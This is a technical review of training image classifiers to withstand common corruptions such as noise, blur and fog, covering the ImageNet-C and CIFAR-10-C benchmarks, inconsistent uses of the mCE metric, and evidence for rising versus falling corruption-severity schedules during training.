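# Corruption schedules in the training of robust image classifiers, and the comparison of methods trained under different protocols

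## Corruption benchmarks, severity levels and training schedules

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "frog" or "truck". Good classifiers make few mistakes on clear photographs of the kind they learned from, but many more when the photographs are noisy, out of focus, foggy or heavily compressed. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a paper on a training method meant to limit these errors, cites a rise from 22% to 64% in the share of pictures misclassified.

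A common corruption is a degradation of this sort (noise, blur, fog, JPEG compression) whose form does not depend on the model under test. That condition separates it from an adversarial perturbation, a small change that an attacker computes in order to fool one particular network. In symbols, corruption robustness is the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big],$$

the chance that classifier $f$ still gives picture $x$ its correct label $y$ after a corruption $c$, drawn from a set $C$, has altered it. Adversarial robustness replaces the average with a worst case over all small changes to the picture.

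The obvious remedy is to corrupt the training images as well. A severity schedule sets how strong the corruption is and whether its strength changes during training. Some researchers would start with clean images and make them steadily worse, while others would start with badly degraded images and clean them up. Others again would mix all strengths throughout training or switch back and forth. Choosing between these proposals requires a shared set of corrupted test images and a shared way of counting errors. Researchers more or less share the test images, but they have been careless about counting errors the same way.

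### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

The standard test pictures come from two datasets that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). For the larger, ImageNet-C, they wrote a program for each of 15 corruption types and applied it to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. Each program runs at five strengths, called severities, which gives 75 test conditions and 3.75 million corrupted pictures. They also wrote one extra corruption per group and kept it out of the main test.

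| Group | Main corruption types | Held-back type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Where possible, the corruption programs vary their output even at a fixed severity, so each image gets a different fog pattern. Hendrycks and Dietterich distribute the corrupted images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artifacts.

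The severity levels, 1 to 5, only rank strength within one corruption type, and the steps between them are uneven. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that a conventionally trained network's accuracy on fog is 96.1%, 94.8%, 94.0%, 90.7% and 74.3% at levels 1 to 5. Three quarters of the drop in accuracy occurs between levels 4 and 5. A training schedule that climbs one level at a time therefore does not raise the difficulty by equal amounts.

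CIFAR-10-C is a smaller counterpart to ImageNet-C that applies the same kinds of corruption to the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, which are 32 pixels square and fall into ten categories. Much of the research on schedules relies on it because it takes little compute. Its contents are less settled than those of ImageNet-C. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists 19 types, the main 15 plus four extras, and *Distribution Mismatch Correction for Improved Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also describes it as a set of 19. Most work uses 15, but Yin and colleagues use speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of the standard list's Gaussian noise and frost, so even averages over 15 types can cover different corruptions.

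Hendrycks and Dietterich also specified that networks should train on the ordinary ImageNet training set, plus any other data the researcher wants, and meet the 15 corruptions only at test time. They permit the usual cropping and mirroring during training, as well as other distortions such as uniform noise. In one place they tell researchers not to train on the test corruptions, while in another they only discourage it and ask those who do so to state it clearly. The worry is that a network fitted to these corruptions would look more robust than it is. In earlier experiments, networks that had learned to cope with one kind of blur did not reliably cope with others. The four held-back corruption types let researchers tune their methods without using the main test.

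This rule affects schedules because every schedule has to use some type of corruption in training. If a network is trained on Gaussian noise and the test includes Gaussian noise, a good score shows that the network can handle a corruption it was trained on, which is a narrower result than robustness to unforeseen corruptions. Raj and Gandhi (2025), in *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, technically follow the rule by training on Gaussian blur, one of the held-back types, although four of their 15 test corruptions are other kinds of blur.

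### Four ways to count errors

Clean error, $E_{\text{clean}}$, is the percentage of uncorrupted test pictures that a classifier labels wrongly, counting only its first guess. Write $E_{s,c}$ for the same percentage on pictures with corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The average corruption error is the plain mean of these percentages over all conditions:

$$\bar{E}=\frac{1}{15\times 5}\sum_{c}\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}.$$

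Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a measure that allows for some corruptions being harder than others. As a yardstick they took AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, and divided each network's errors on a corruption by AlexNet's errors on the same corruption. This ratio is the corruption error, CE, and its mean over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, mCE:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}},\qquad \mathrm{mCE}=\frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

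Researchers usually multiply by 100, so AlexNet scores exactly 100 and lower is better.

Their last measure, relative CE, counts only the errors that a corruption adds to those the network makes anyway:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}\big(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

Its mean over the 15 types is the relative mCE.

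ResNet-50 is a 50-layer convolutional network, the default in much of this research. Its clean error here is 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%. The table gives an example with one corruption from each group. AlexNet's errors (means over the five severities) and both kinds of CE come from Hendrycks and Dietterich, and ResNet-50's own error is calculated from them by multiplication.

| Corruption | AlexNet error | ResNet-50 CE | ResNet-50 error | ResNet-50 relative CE |
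|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6% | 80 | 70.9% | 104 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0% | 75 | 61.5% | 97 |
| Brightness | 56.5% | 57 | 32.2% | 62 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7% | 77 | 46.7% | 132 |

Over these four corruptions alone, ResNet-50 has an mCE of (80 + 75 + 57 + 77) / 4, or 72.3, and an average corruption error of 52.8%. Over all 15, its published mCE is 76.7, and the same multiplication gives an average corruption error of about 61% for the same network on the same images.

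To compute the relative CE on Gaussian noise, one first subtracts the clean errors: (70.9 − 23.9) / (88.6 − 43.5) = 1.04, or 104 as a percentage. Wang and colleagues print the formula with brackets around the subtractions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich omit them, so a reader could subtract the clean error once from the sum over five severities, instead of five times, and get 83.

ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet on JPEG-compressed images, but its relative CE there is 132 because its error is much lower on clean images and rises more under compression. Its relative mCE over all corruptions is 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet, and that most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy. That is a fair reading, but relative mCE should be reported with clean error, because a network that does poorly on clean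 images has less accuracy to lose.

### Three meanings of "mCE"

Dividing by AlexNet's error rates gives more weight in the mCE to corruptions on which AlexNet makes fewer errors. Lowering a classifier's error rate by one percentage point reduces the CE by 1.8 points on brightness, where AlexNet's error rate is 56.5%, but by 1.1 points on impulse noise, where it is 92.3%. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, in which case the mCE is the average corruption error, and later authors have used other baselines.

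Yin and colleagues calculate mCE by dividing by the errors of their own conventionally trained Wide ResNet, which therefore scores 100. On CIFAR-10-C they report an mCE of 64 for AutoAugment (a set of image transformations that an automated search selected for clean accuracy), 98 for training with Gaussian noise, and 108 for adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered by an attack. Adversarial training is thus worse than conventional training by mCE, but it has the lower plain average error in the same experiment, misclassifying 19% of the corrupted images compared with 23% for the conventional network.

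The conflict comes from the denominators. On brightness, the conventional network has an error of 5.1%, and adversarial training raises it to 13%. That is a loss of about eight percentage points but a ratio of 2.55, so this one corruption enters the mean as 255. On impulse noise, adversarial training lowers the error from 45.7% to 31.2%, a gain of more than fourteen points and a ratio of 0.68. In the mean, the moderate loss on an easy corruption therefore outweighs the large gain on a hard one. Changing the baseline can reverse the order of two methods, so the remark that any baseline will do is too strong.

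Raj and Gandhi use "mCE" to mean the average percentage of errors over all corruptions and severities, without dividing by AlexNet's errors as Hendrycks and Dietterich do. A conventionally trained ResNet-18 has an mCE of 53.7 in Raj and Gandhi's experiments on ImageNet-100-C, which covers a tenth of the ImageNet categories, and 84.7 in Hendrycks and Dietterich's on the full ImageNet-C. Without the division, the 84.7 becomes an average corruption error of about 67%. The difference in definition therefore accounts for more than half of the gap, and differences in data and training account for the rest.

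Other papers also use "mCE" for different measures. Both *VITA* (2022) and *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) use it for unnormalized errors on CIFAR and for errors divided by AlexNet's on ImageNet. *PushPull-Net* (2024) calls the unnormalized mean "mCE" and the ratio to a baseline "mrCE". Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues are more careful, reporting an unnormalized corruption error on CIFAR and keeping "mCE" for ImageNet. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both measures, which is the most useful practice. Wang and colleagues criticize published results for this inconsistency and use AlexNet as the common baseline in their own benchmark.

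From here on, mCE means only the measure divided by AlexNet's errors. This report calls the undivided mean the average corruption error, even where a paper uses another name, and states the denominator for any score that uses a different one. The average corruption error can be calculated from the CEs for every corruption, because AlexNet's errors are public (*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them to six decimals), but not from the mCE alone.

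### Severity as a function of time

Let training last $T$ epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training pictures, and let $s(t)$ be the strength of the corruption at time $t$, with $s=0$ for clean pictures and $s_{\max}$ for the strongest corruption in use. The unit may be the benchmark's severity level or something more physical, such as the width of a blur or the standard deviation of added noise. In their simplest versions the rival schedules look like this:

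| Schedule | Strength at time $t$ |
|---|---|
| Rising | $s(t)=s_{\max}\,t/T$ |
| Falling | $s(t)=s_{\max}\,(1-t/T)$ |
| Mixed-severity | $s$ drawn at random from $[0,s_{\max}]$ for each picture, at every $t$ |
| Interleaved | $s(t)=0$ in even epochs, $s_{\max}$ in odd epochs |

A rising schedule is any schedule that starts with clean or mildly corrupted images and ends with strongly corrupted ones. The increase need not be linear, and can happen in steps or begin after a long delay. Few studies have tested rising schedules directly on image classifiers, and mixed-severity training is much more common. Yin and colleagues' training with Gaussian noise is close to mixed-severity training. At each iteration, they draw a noise strength uniformly between zero and a maximum, which is 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.4 for ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

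Raj and Gandhi write their schedules as lists of pairs, each giving a number of epochs and a blur width. Their falling schedule for CIFAR-10 is {(13, 2), (27, 1), (160, 0)}: 13 epochs with $s=2$, 27 with $s=1$ and 160 with clean pictures. A rising schedule, {(13, 0), (27, 1), (160, 2)}, serves as a control. The falling schedule also uses what they call replay. After the first stage, each picture gets a blur width drawn from all the widths used so far, in proportion to the epochs allotted to each, so about one picture in five is still blurred in the last 160, nominally clean, epochs. Such a schedule is a probability distribution over strengths that changes with $t$. A plain rising or falling schedule puts all the probability on one value at a time, and in mixed-severity training the distribution stays fixed. Raj and Gandhi also test a variant that holds the blur width at 2 and gradually reduces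 the share of blurred pictures, so a falling schedule can lower the share of corrupted pictures as well as the severity of the corruption.

Exposure measures how much corruption a network is trained on. It is the sum of $s$ over every presentation of every picture, or, per training picture, the sum of $s(t)$ over the epochs. All four schedules in the table have the same exposure, $s_{\max}T/2$ per picture (on average, for the mixed one, if the random draw is uniform), and differ only in order. Schedules in actual experiments are seldom so well matched. Taken as written and without replay, Raj and Gandhi's falling list has an exposure of 13×2 + 27×1 = 53, and the rising list 27×1 + 160×2 = 347, so a difference in results between them could come from the order or the amount of corruption. Even equal exposures may not mean equal amounts of corruption, because the sum treats one picture at $s=2$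 as equal to two at $s=1$, and the fog figures above show that this can be badly wrong.

### Training protocol and data pipeline

A schedule is one choice among many. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, describe the accuracy of a model schematically as

$$\text{accuracy}=f(\mathcal{A},\mathcal{T},\mathcal{N}),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the architecture (the design of the network's layers and connections), $\mathcal{T}$ the training setting and $\mathcal{N}$ the noise in the measurement. The second term can be large. The original recipe for ResNet-50 gives 75.3% accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, and the best of their own recipes gives 80.4% with the architecture unchanged. When they repeated one recipe with 100 different random seeds, the results had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. These figures concern clean accuracy, but nothing suggests that accuracy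 on corrupted pictures would be less sensitive.

Here, "training protocol" means everything besides the architecture that shapes the trained model: the data, the augmentation (random alterations of the training images, including corruptions), the severity schedule, the optimiser and its settings, the length of training, any pre-training on other data, and the effort spent on tuning. Tuning is easy to forget, but if a team tries fifty settings for its new method and one for the old, the two methods have different protocols even if everything else is the same.

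The data pipeline is a less visible part of the protocol. It consists of the steps that turn a stored image file into the network's input: decoding, resizing, cropping, corrupting, and normalising the pixel values to a standard range. The order of these steps can change what a given severity means. For example, a blur that is eight pixels wide when applied is only about four pixels wide after the image is shrunk to half its size. The pipeline for test images also varies. Yin and colleagues corrupted the ImageNet images in memory, which avoided the extra JPEG compression of the distributed files, and *CEB Improves Model Robustness* notes that slightly different pipelines are in use for ImageNet-C.

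This raises two questions. The first is whether severity $s(t)$ should rise, fall, stay mixed or alternate during training, and whether the order matters at all once exposure is equal. The second is what a published score shows about an architecture $\mathcal{A}$ when its rival was trained under a different protocol $\mathcal{T}$, since each score usually reflects both the architecture and its protocol. Using the same protocol for both may not be enough to make the comparison fair. Wightman and colleagues point out that the best recipe for one design need not be the best for another, so a shared recipe can still favour one architecture.

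## The case for raising severity gradually

Networks trained on heavily corrupted images can underfit, meaning that they fit even their training data badly. Advocates of a rising schedule try to avoid this by postponing strong corruption until the network can recognise clean or mildly corrupted images.

Raj and Gandhi's control, in which blur increases during training, is one of the few direct tests of this idea on an image classifier. Most of the other evidence comes from adversarial training, learning without labels and image denoising, so it supports the idea only by analogy.

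### Underfitting on strongly corrupted images

In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) trained a network to rank pictures by similarity and added Gaussian noise to the training images. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ranking score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and 5,065 at 0.2, which is 31% below the score without noise. They called this underfitting. However, the task was not classification, and a lower score does not prove that the network fitted its training data badly.

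Their remedy was to change the loss and leave the noise level alone. In stability training, the network learns the task only from the clean picture $x$, and a second term penalises any difference between its outputs on $x$ and on a noisy copy $x'$:

$$L = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big).$$

Later results with stability training conflict. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, used it to fine-tune a ResNet-50 for five epochs. Every combination of noise strength and $\alpha$ they tried gave a worse mCE than the ordinary network's 76.7. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, found that on ImageNet stability training matched or beat plain augmentation for specific distortions and was less sensitive to its settings.

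To save computation, Zheng and colleagues first trained without noise and added the stability term only during fine-tuning. They report the same final performance as when they used the term from the beginning.

Dodge and Karam (2017) studied classification in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*. They fine-tuned VGG16, a convolutional network already trained on clean ImageNet pictures, on noisy images, blurred images or both. Half of each batch stayed clean and the other half was distorted at random strengths, a form of mixed-severity training. The table gives their summary score over ten distortion levels (higher is better) on two collections of object photographs.

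| Fine-tuned on | Caltech-101, noise | Caltech-101, blur | Caltech-256, noise | Caltech-256, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Noisy images | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Blurred images | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

Training on distorted images helped a great deal. The network trained on both distortions did slightly worse on blur than the network whose only training distortion was blur, and Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the paper as addressing underfitting. That description is generous, because only a quarter of the combined network's training images were blurred, compared with half for the blur-only network, and this difference could explain the shortfall. Every network also started from weights trained on clean pictures, so the experiment cannot show how strong corruption affects a network that starts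 untrained.

### Why a mild start might help

The stability argument begins with that untrained network, whose weights are random. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of images and uses it to make a small change to the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

A linear classifier shows what noise does to the estimate. With $K$ equally common categories and all weights at zero, the classifier gives every category a probability of $1/K$. For a picture $x$, the gradient for the weights of category $k$ is

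$$\left(\tfrac{1}{K}-y_k\right)x,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if the picture belongs to category $k$ and 0 otherwise. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ turns $x$ into $x+\sigma\varepsilon$. The noise averages out over many pictures, so the expected gradient stays the same, but in a batch of $B$ pictures it adds

$$\frac{\sigma^2(K-1)}{K^2B}$$

to the variance of each component. Doubling the noise quadruples this term, and it takes a batch four times as large to bring it back down. Blur has a different effect. It removes fine detail, which shrinks the gradient for any weights that depend on that detail.

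At the start of training, the early layers of a deep network receive their gradient through later layers that are also random, so a poor signal can get worse as it passes back. If the corruption hides the object completely, nothing visible in the picture predicts the label, and the loss is lowest when the network gives every category the same probability. A new network already does roughly that, so it learns nothing useful from such pictures.

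On this account, a mild start lets the network form useful features while the gradient is still clear. When the severity rises a little, most of those features still respond to the object, and training only has to adjust them. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give much the same reason in *Ditch the Denoiser* for training on cleaned-up images first. They expect the first phase to supply a stable starting point for the noisy one.

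The linear example also shows a weakness in the argument. The average gradient still points in the right direction, so noise slows learning but does not prevent it, and larger batches, a lower learning rate or rescaled gradients might help as much as a ramp. Mixed-severity training also includes mildly corrupted images from the first batch, because drawing severity uniformly puts about half the images below half the maximum. The argument is therefore much stronger against constant heavy corruption than against mixed severities.

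### Replacing mild images or widening the range

There are two kinds of linear ramp, and they differ only in how they use the current severity:

1. Choose the number of epochs $T$, a starting severity $s_0$ and a final severity $s_{\max}$, and give the network random weights.
2. At epoch $t$, set $s(t)=s_0+(s_{\max}-s_0)\,t/T$.
3. For each picture, choose a corruption type and a severity $u$. A replacing ramp uses $u=s(t)$. A widening ramp draws $u$ uniformly from $[0,s(t)]$.
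4. Corrupt the picture at severity $u$, compute the loss against its original label and update the weights.
5. Go on to the next epoch and repeat from step 2.

By the end of a replacing ramp, the network trains only on strongly corrupted pictures and may lose accuracy on clean ones. A widening ramp keeps the mildly corrupted pictures, so it ends as mixed-severity training. If both ramps start from zero, the widening ramp has half the exposure of the replacing one, because the average severity it draws is half the current limit.

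Training on easy examples before hard ones is called curriculum learning. Lu and colleagues restate a formal definition from Bengio and colleagues (2009), which has three conditions: the training distribution becomes more varied over time, no example's unnormalised weight ever falls, and training ends on the distribution the network is meant for. A widening ramp meets all three if that distribution is a uniform mixture of severities. A replacing ramp breaks the second because it drops the clean images. The definition therefore fits widening better, although Lu and colleagues note that researchers often relax the last two conditions in practice.

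Markou (2026), in *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser*, used a widening ramp to train a network that removes noise from colour photographs without any information about the noise's strength. For each training patch, Markou drew the standard deviation of the noise uniformly between zero and an upper bound, which rose linearly from 0.025 to 0.25 over 100 epochs:

$$\sigma_{\max}(t)=0.025+0.225\,\frac{t}{100}.$$

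The average noise strength over the whole run is about 0.069, compared with 0.125 for drawing from the full range throughout. Only about 17% of patches have noise above 0.125, where the full range would give 50%. This ramp therefore nearly halves the amount of corruption as well as changing its order.

Markou states that the narrow start "stabilizes early optimization" but reports only one trained network and no ablations (repeat runs with one ingredient removed). The run also used a ten-epoch learning-rate warm-up and a cap on gradient size, either of which could have kept it stable. The finished network worked on noise three times as strong as any in training, but Markou attributes this to the network's lack of additive constants, so it is not evidence for the ramp.

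A ramp that suits denoising may also do little for classification. A denoiser has a target value for every pixel, and at low noise it can nearly solve the task by copying its input, while a classifier has only one label per image and no such shortcut.

### Attacks of rising strength

Adversarial training is a closer parallel, because the network is a classifier. In *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, Cai, Liu and Song (2018) gradually raised the strength of the attack during training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Their attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters a picture in $k$ steps, each chosen to increase the network's loss.

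Training begins with clean images, at $k=0$. The procedure tracks accuracy on validation images against every attack up to the current $k$. When ten epochs pass without improvement, it restores the best weights and raises $k$ by one, up to 7 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for SVHN. The largest permitted change to a pixel stays the same (8/255 on CIFAR-10). Once training has moved past clean images, each increase makes the attack more effective within the same limit, so raising $k$ is only loosely comparable to raising severity.

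Cai and colleagues also worried about overfitting, whereas the usual concern is underfitting. When they trained against the strongest attack from the start, accuracy on attacked test images at first rose faster than with the curriculum. It then peaked at about 45% and declined, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising.

Their full method has two additions. Batch mixing gives each attack strength reached so far an equal share of every batch, so the ramp adds stronger attacks without dropping weaker ones. Quantisation rounds every pixel of a test picture to a 4-bit value, which often removes small changes. The table shows the percentage of test pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly under all the attacks they tried.

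| Training | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Constant strength | 45.39 | 19.59 |
| Constant strength, quantisation | 46.27 | 19.59 |
| Rising strength | 41.09 | 0.00 |
| Rising strength, quantisation | 62.78 | 62.39 |
| Rising strength, batch mixing | 2.85 | 0.43 |
| Batch mixing, quantisation, no rise | 39.90 | 72.67 |
| Rising strength, batch mixing, quantisation | 65.93 | 75.66 |

The rising schedule alone did worse than constant strength on both datasets, partly because the networks forgot earlier attacks. On SVHN, accuracy against the six-step attack was close to 100% after training at $k=7$ but below 10% during training at $k=9$. Batch mixing largely prevented this forgetting, raising accuracy against all the strengths used in training from 10.72% to 79.02% on SVHN and from 67.48% to 73.36% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with batch mixing still failed against attacks with more steps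 than they had trained on, which is why their scores in the table are low.

With mixing and quantisation in place, the rising schedule added 26 percentage points on CIFAR-10 but only 3 on SVHN. For DenseNet-161, another convolutional network, it added about 33 points on each dataset. The schedule's effect therefore depends on the architecture and on the other methods used with it, which is called an interaction. It also depends heavily on quantisation, which Cai and colleagues acknowledge other researchers had easily broken when it was the only defence.

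A method with a similar name has less to do with schedules. In *Towards Noise-Robust Neural Networks via Progressive Adversarial Training* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2019), "progressive" mainly means that each training step contains $k$ smaller steps, each of which adds to the perturbation and then updates the network. The supplement mentions that the perturbation size also rises gradually, motivated by curriculum learning, but it gives no schedule for the increase and no comparison with training without it.

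Yu and colleagues tested on equal shares of clean, attacked and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. When the test used the weaker of two PGD attacks and all corruption types, their method reached 85.27% accuracy, compared with 80.95% for ordinary adversarial training, 80.72% for training with Gaussian noise and 69.01% for conventional training.

The gain seems to come from the inner steps. With $k=1$ the method scored 68.30% on the same test, slightly below conventional training, and with $k=2$ it scored 85.41%. If the perturbation also grew gradually in the $k=1$ run, that growth did not visibly improve accuracy. The comparison also favours the new method because, although all methods trained for 80 epochs, three inner steps give the network three weight updates for every one in ordinary training.

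### From denoised to noisy images

The experiments in *Ditch the Denoiser* use ordinary random noise and replace the gradual ramp with a single switch from denoised to noisy images. Lu and colleagues assume that only noisy images are available. They train a denoiser on these images, train the main network on the denoised copies, and then continue training it on the noisy originals. They train the main network with DINOv2, a self-supervised method that learns from unlabelled images by matching the network's outputs for different views of the same image. To measure accuracy, they freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its outputs.

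The shortest runs on ImageNet-100 used denoised images for 140 epochs and then noisy images for 60, while the baseline used noisy images for all 200. The test images had the same kind of noise. The table gives accuracy in per cent and noise strength on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Gaussian noise | Noisy only, 200 epochs | Denoised first, 200 epochs | Noisy only, 1,000 epochs | Denoised first, 1,000 epochs |
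|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 65.0 | 72.8 | 76.5 | 78.1 |
| 100 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| 255 | 35.8 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 59.0 |

More exposure to corruption cannot explain the large gains in the short runs, because the network trained on noisy images for only 60 epochs instead of 200. At a noise strength of 100, however, the advantage shrinks from 12.7 points to 2.0 when training is five times as long. On the full ImageNet, switching from denoised to noisy images after 30 of 100 epochs raised accuracy from 70.7% to 70.9% at that strength, and from 51.0% to 53.5% at a strength of 255. Most of the benefit is faster learning, which matters when training time is short.

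Some of the benefit also comes from the learning rate. Lu and colleagues restart the learning-rate schedule when they switch to noisy images. In separate runs at a noise strength of 100, using denoised images alone gave nearly twice the improvement of the restart alone, and combining them gave more than the sum of the two gains. They argue that, without a restart, the learning rate is too low late in training for the network to adapt to noise.

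Combining a linear ramp with an ordinary decaying learning rate is a problem because the strongest corruption arrives when the learning rate is lowest. In Markou's run, a cosine decay to zero would have kept the learning rate at or below about 3% of its peak for the last ten epochs, while the noise limit rose from 0.23 to 0.25.

The gain also depends on the self-supervised method. At a noise strength of 100, the same switch improved DINOv2 by 12.7 points but SimSiam by only 0.9. Moving the switch from epoch 140 to 130 or 120 made no consistent difference.

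### Ordering images by difficulty

Many curricula for image classifiers change which images the network trains on without changing corruption severity. Their results do not show that severity should rise during training, because an image's difficulty depends on more than how corrupted it is. A clear photograph of an unusual frog may be harder to classify than a slightly noisy picture of a typical one.

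Aizawa and Hayashi (2025), in *Flatness-aware Curriculum Learning via Adversarial Difficulty*, are an example. They rate an image as difficult if a small adversarial change greatly increases the network's loss relative to its loss on the clean image:

$$\xi=\frac{\big|\ell(x^{\text{adv}})-\ell(x)\big|}{\ell(x)+\delta},$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, $x^{\text{adv}}$ the altered image and $\delta$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. In the basic version, training uses only images below a difficulty threshold, and the threshold rises over time. The altered images serve to measure difficulty, and the training images themselves undergo only random cropping and mirroring.

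They combine this with sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 trained without the optimiser or the curriculum had an average corruption error of 25.9%. The optimiser alone lowered the error to 24.2%, and adding a variant of the curriculum lowered it to 24.0%. With three seeds and standard deviations of 0.26 to 0.39 points, the curriculum's gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance. On CIFAR-100-C, the counterpart with 100 categories, the error fell from 50.1% with the optimiser alone to 49.1% with the curriculum added.

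### Failed runs and variation between runs

A claim about stability needs evidence about the course of training, such as sudden jumps in the loss, failed runs, or variation between runs that differ only in random seed. Most of these studies focus on final accuracy, which could improve for other reasons.

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) report the clearest rescue of a failed run. They applied adversarial training to DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which is a network that splits a picture into patches and relates them to each other. They combined the attacks with strong augmentation from RandAugment, which applies random distortions, and from Mixup and CutMix, which blend or splice pairs of pictures. Training collapsed, and the network classified only about 4% of attacked pictures correctly. Bai and colleagues concluded that the combined images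 were too hard to learn from.

Increasing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs, for example by raising RandAugment's strength from 1 to 9, improved accuracy on attacked images to about 44%. In a 100-epoch run, such a warm-up lowers RandAugment's total strength by less than 5%, so the timing must have mattered far more than the amount.

This supports only a short warm-up, not a ramp over the whole run, because augmentation stayed at full strength for the other 90 epochs and the attack's size limit never changed. The warm-up prevented the collapse while letting the network keep the strong augmentation it needed. Removing that augmentation and using a recipe designed for convolutional networks also prevented the collapse, but accuracy under a stronger attack was 8.4 points lower.

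Cai and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on SVHN at constant attack strength, and the network made no progress on its training data for a long time. They found no obvious bug and suspected that the network was too small. Their complete method reached 75.66% with the same network, but the rising schedule without the method's other additions scored zero.

Lu and colleagues measured variation between runs directly, in a small experiment on handwritten digits. They trained a network with one hidden layer, without labels, 17 times under each condition. Fifty epochs on noisy digits gave an accuracy of 64.55% on noisy test digits, with a standard deviation of 3.47 points. Thirty epochs on clean digits followed by twenty on noisy ones gave 83.05%, with a standard deviation of 0.45 points. This is good evidence that a clean start can make training more consistent, but the experiment used a tiny network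 and one noise level, and it compared the clean start only with constant noise, not with mixed severities.

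## The case for starting with degraded images

Other researchers prefer a falling schedule, which starts with the most degraded images. For image classifiers, the degradation is nearly always blur or low resolution, and the argument for this schedule comes from research on infants' eyesight.

### Infant vision and coarse structure

Newborn babies typically have an acuity below 20/600, meaning that they must be closer than 20 feet to see a detail that an adult with normal sight can see at 600. Their sight sharpens over the first few years. Children who have cataracts removed some years after birth miss this blurred stage, and they later have trouble judging how the features of a face fit together. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period, a time early in life when children must see faces to learn to process them.

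Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018), in *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, proposed that these children's first vision is too sharp. On their account, poor early acuity makes the visual cortex combine information over large areas, which later helps with recognising faces. They tested this by training a convolutional network to recognise faces from sharp images, blurred images, or one followed by the other. Starting with blur gave the network larger receptive fields (the areas of the picture that affect a unit's response) and better recognition across a range of resolutions.

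The proposed mechanism is easiest to see in the mathematics of blur. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbours, and its width $\sigma$ is in pixels. It multiplies the contrast of a pattern that repeats every $\lambda$ pixels by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}.$$

Gaussian blur with $\sigma=2$ pixels leaves a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels with 0.7% of its contrast, and one that repeats every 16 pixels with 73%. Filters for fine texture therefore receive almost no gradient, and the network has to lower its loss by using broad shapes. Advocates hope it will keep using them once the images are sharp. Noise and blur mostly damage fine detail, so a network that relies on broad shapes should classify noisy and blurred images more accurately.

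Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, replicated the face experiment but rejected the conclusion. The test included blurred faces, which favoured any network that had trained on some. They added a network that trained on a mixture of blurred and sharp faces for all 500 epochs, and it did better at every level of blur than the network trained on blurred faces for 250 epochs and then sharp ones for 250. Both networks had the same exposure to blurred faces, so starting with blur was worse than mixing. They also confirmed that early blur enlarges receptive fields, but these features transferred less well to new faces and indoor scenes than features learned from sharp images.

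Results for ordinary objects are weaker still. Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023), in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, trained AlexNet on 16 broad ImageNet categories and lowered the blur $\sigma$ from 4 to 0 over the first 40 of 60 epochs. This network was only slightly better on blurred images than one trained on sharp images, whereas a network trained with half of each batch blurred throughout was much better. Total blur exposure, measured as $\sigma$ summed over epochs, was similar, at 100 for the falling schedule and 120 for the mixture. The paper cites two other groups that could not make object recognition robust to blur by starting with blurred images, although one of them had succeeded with faces.

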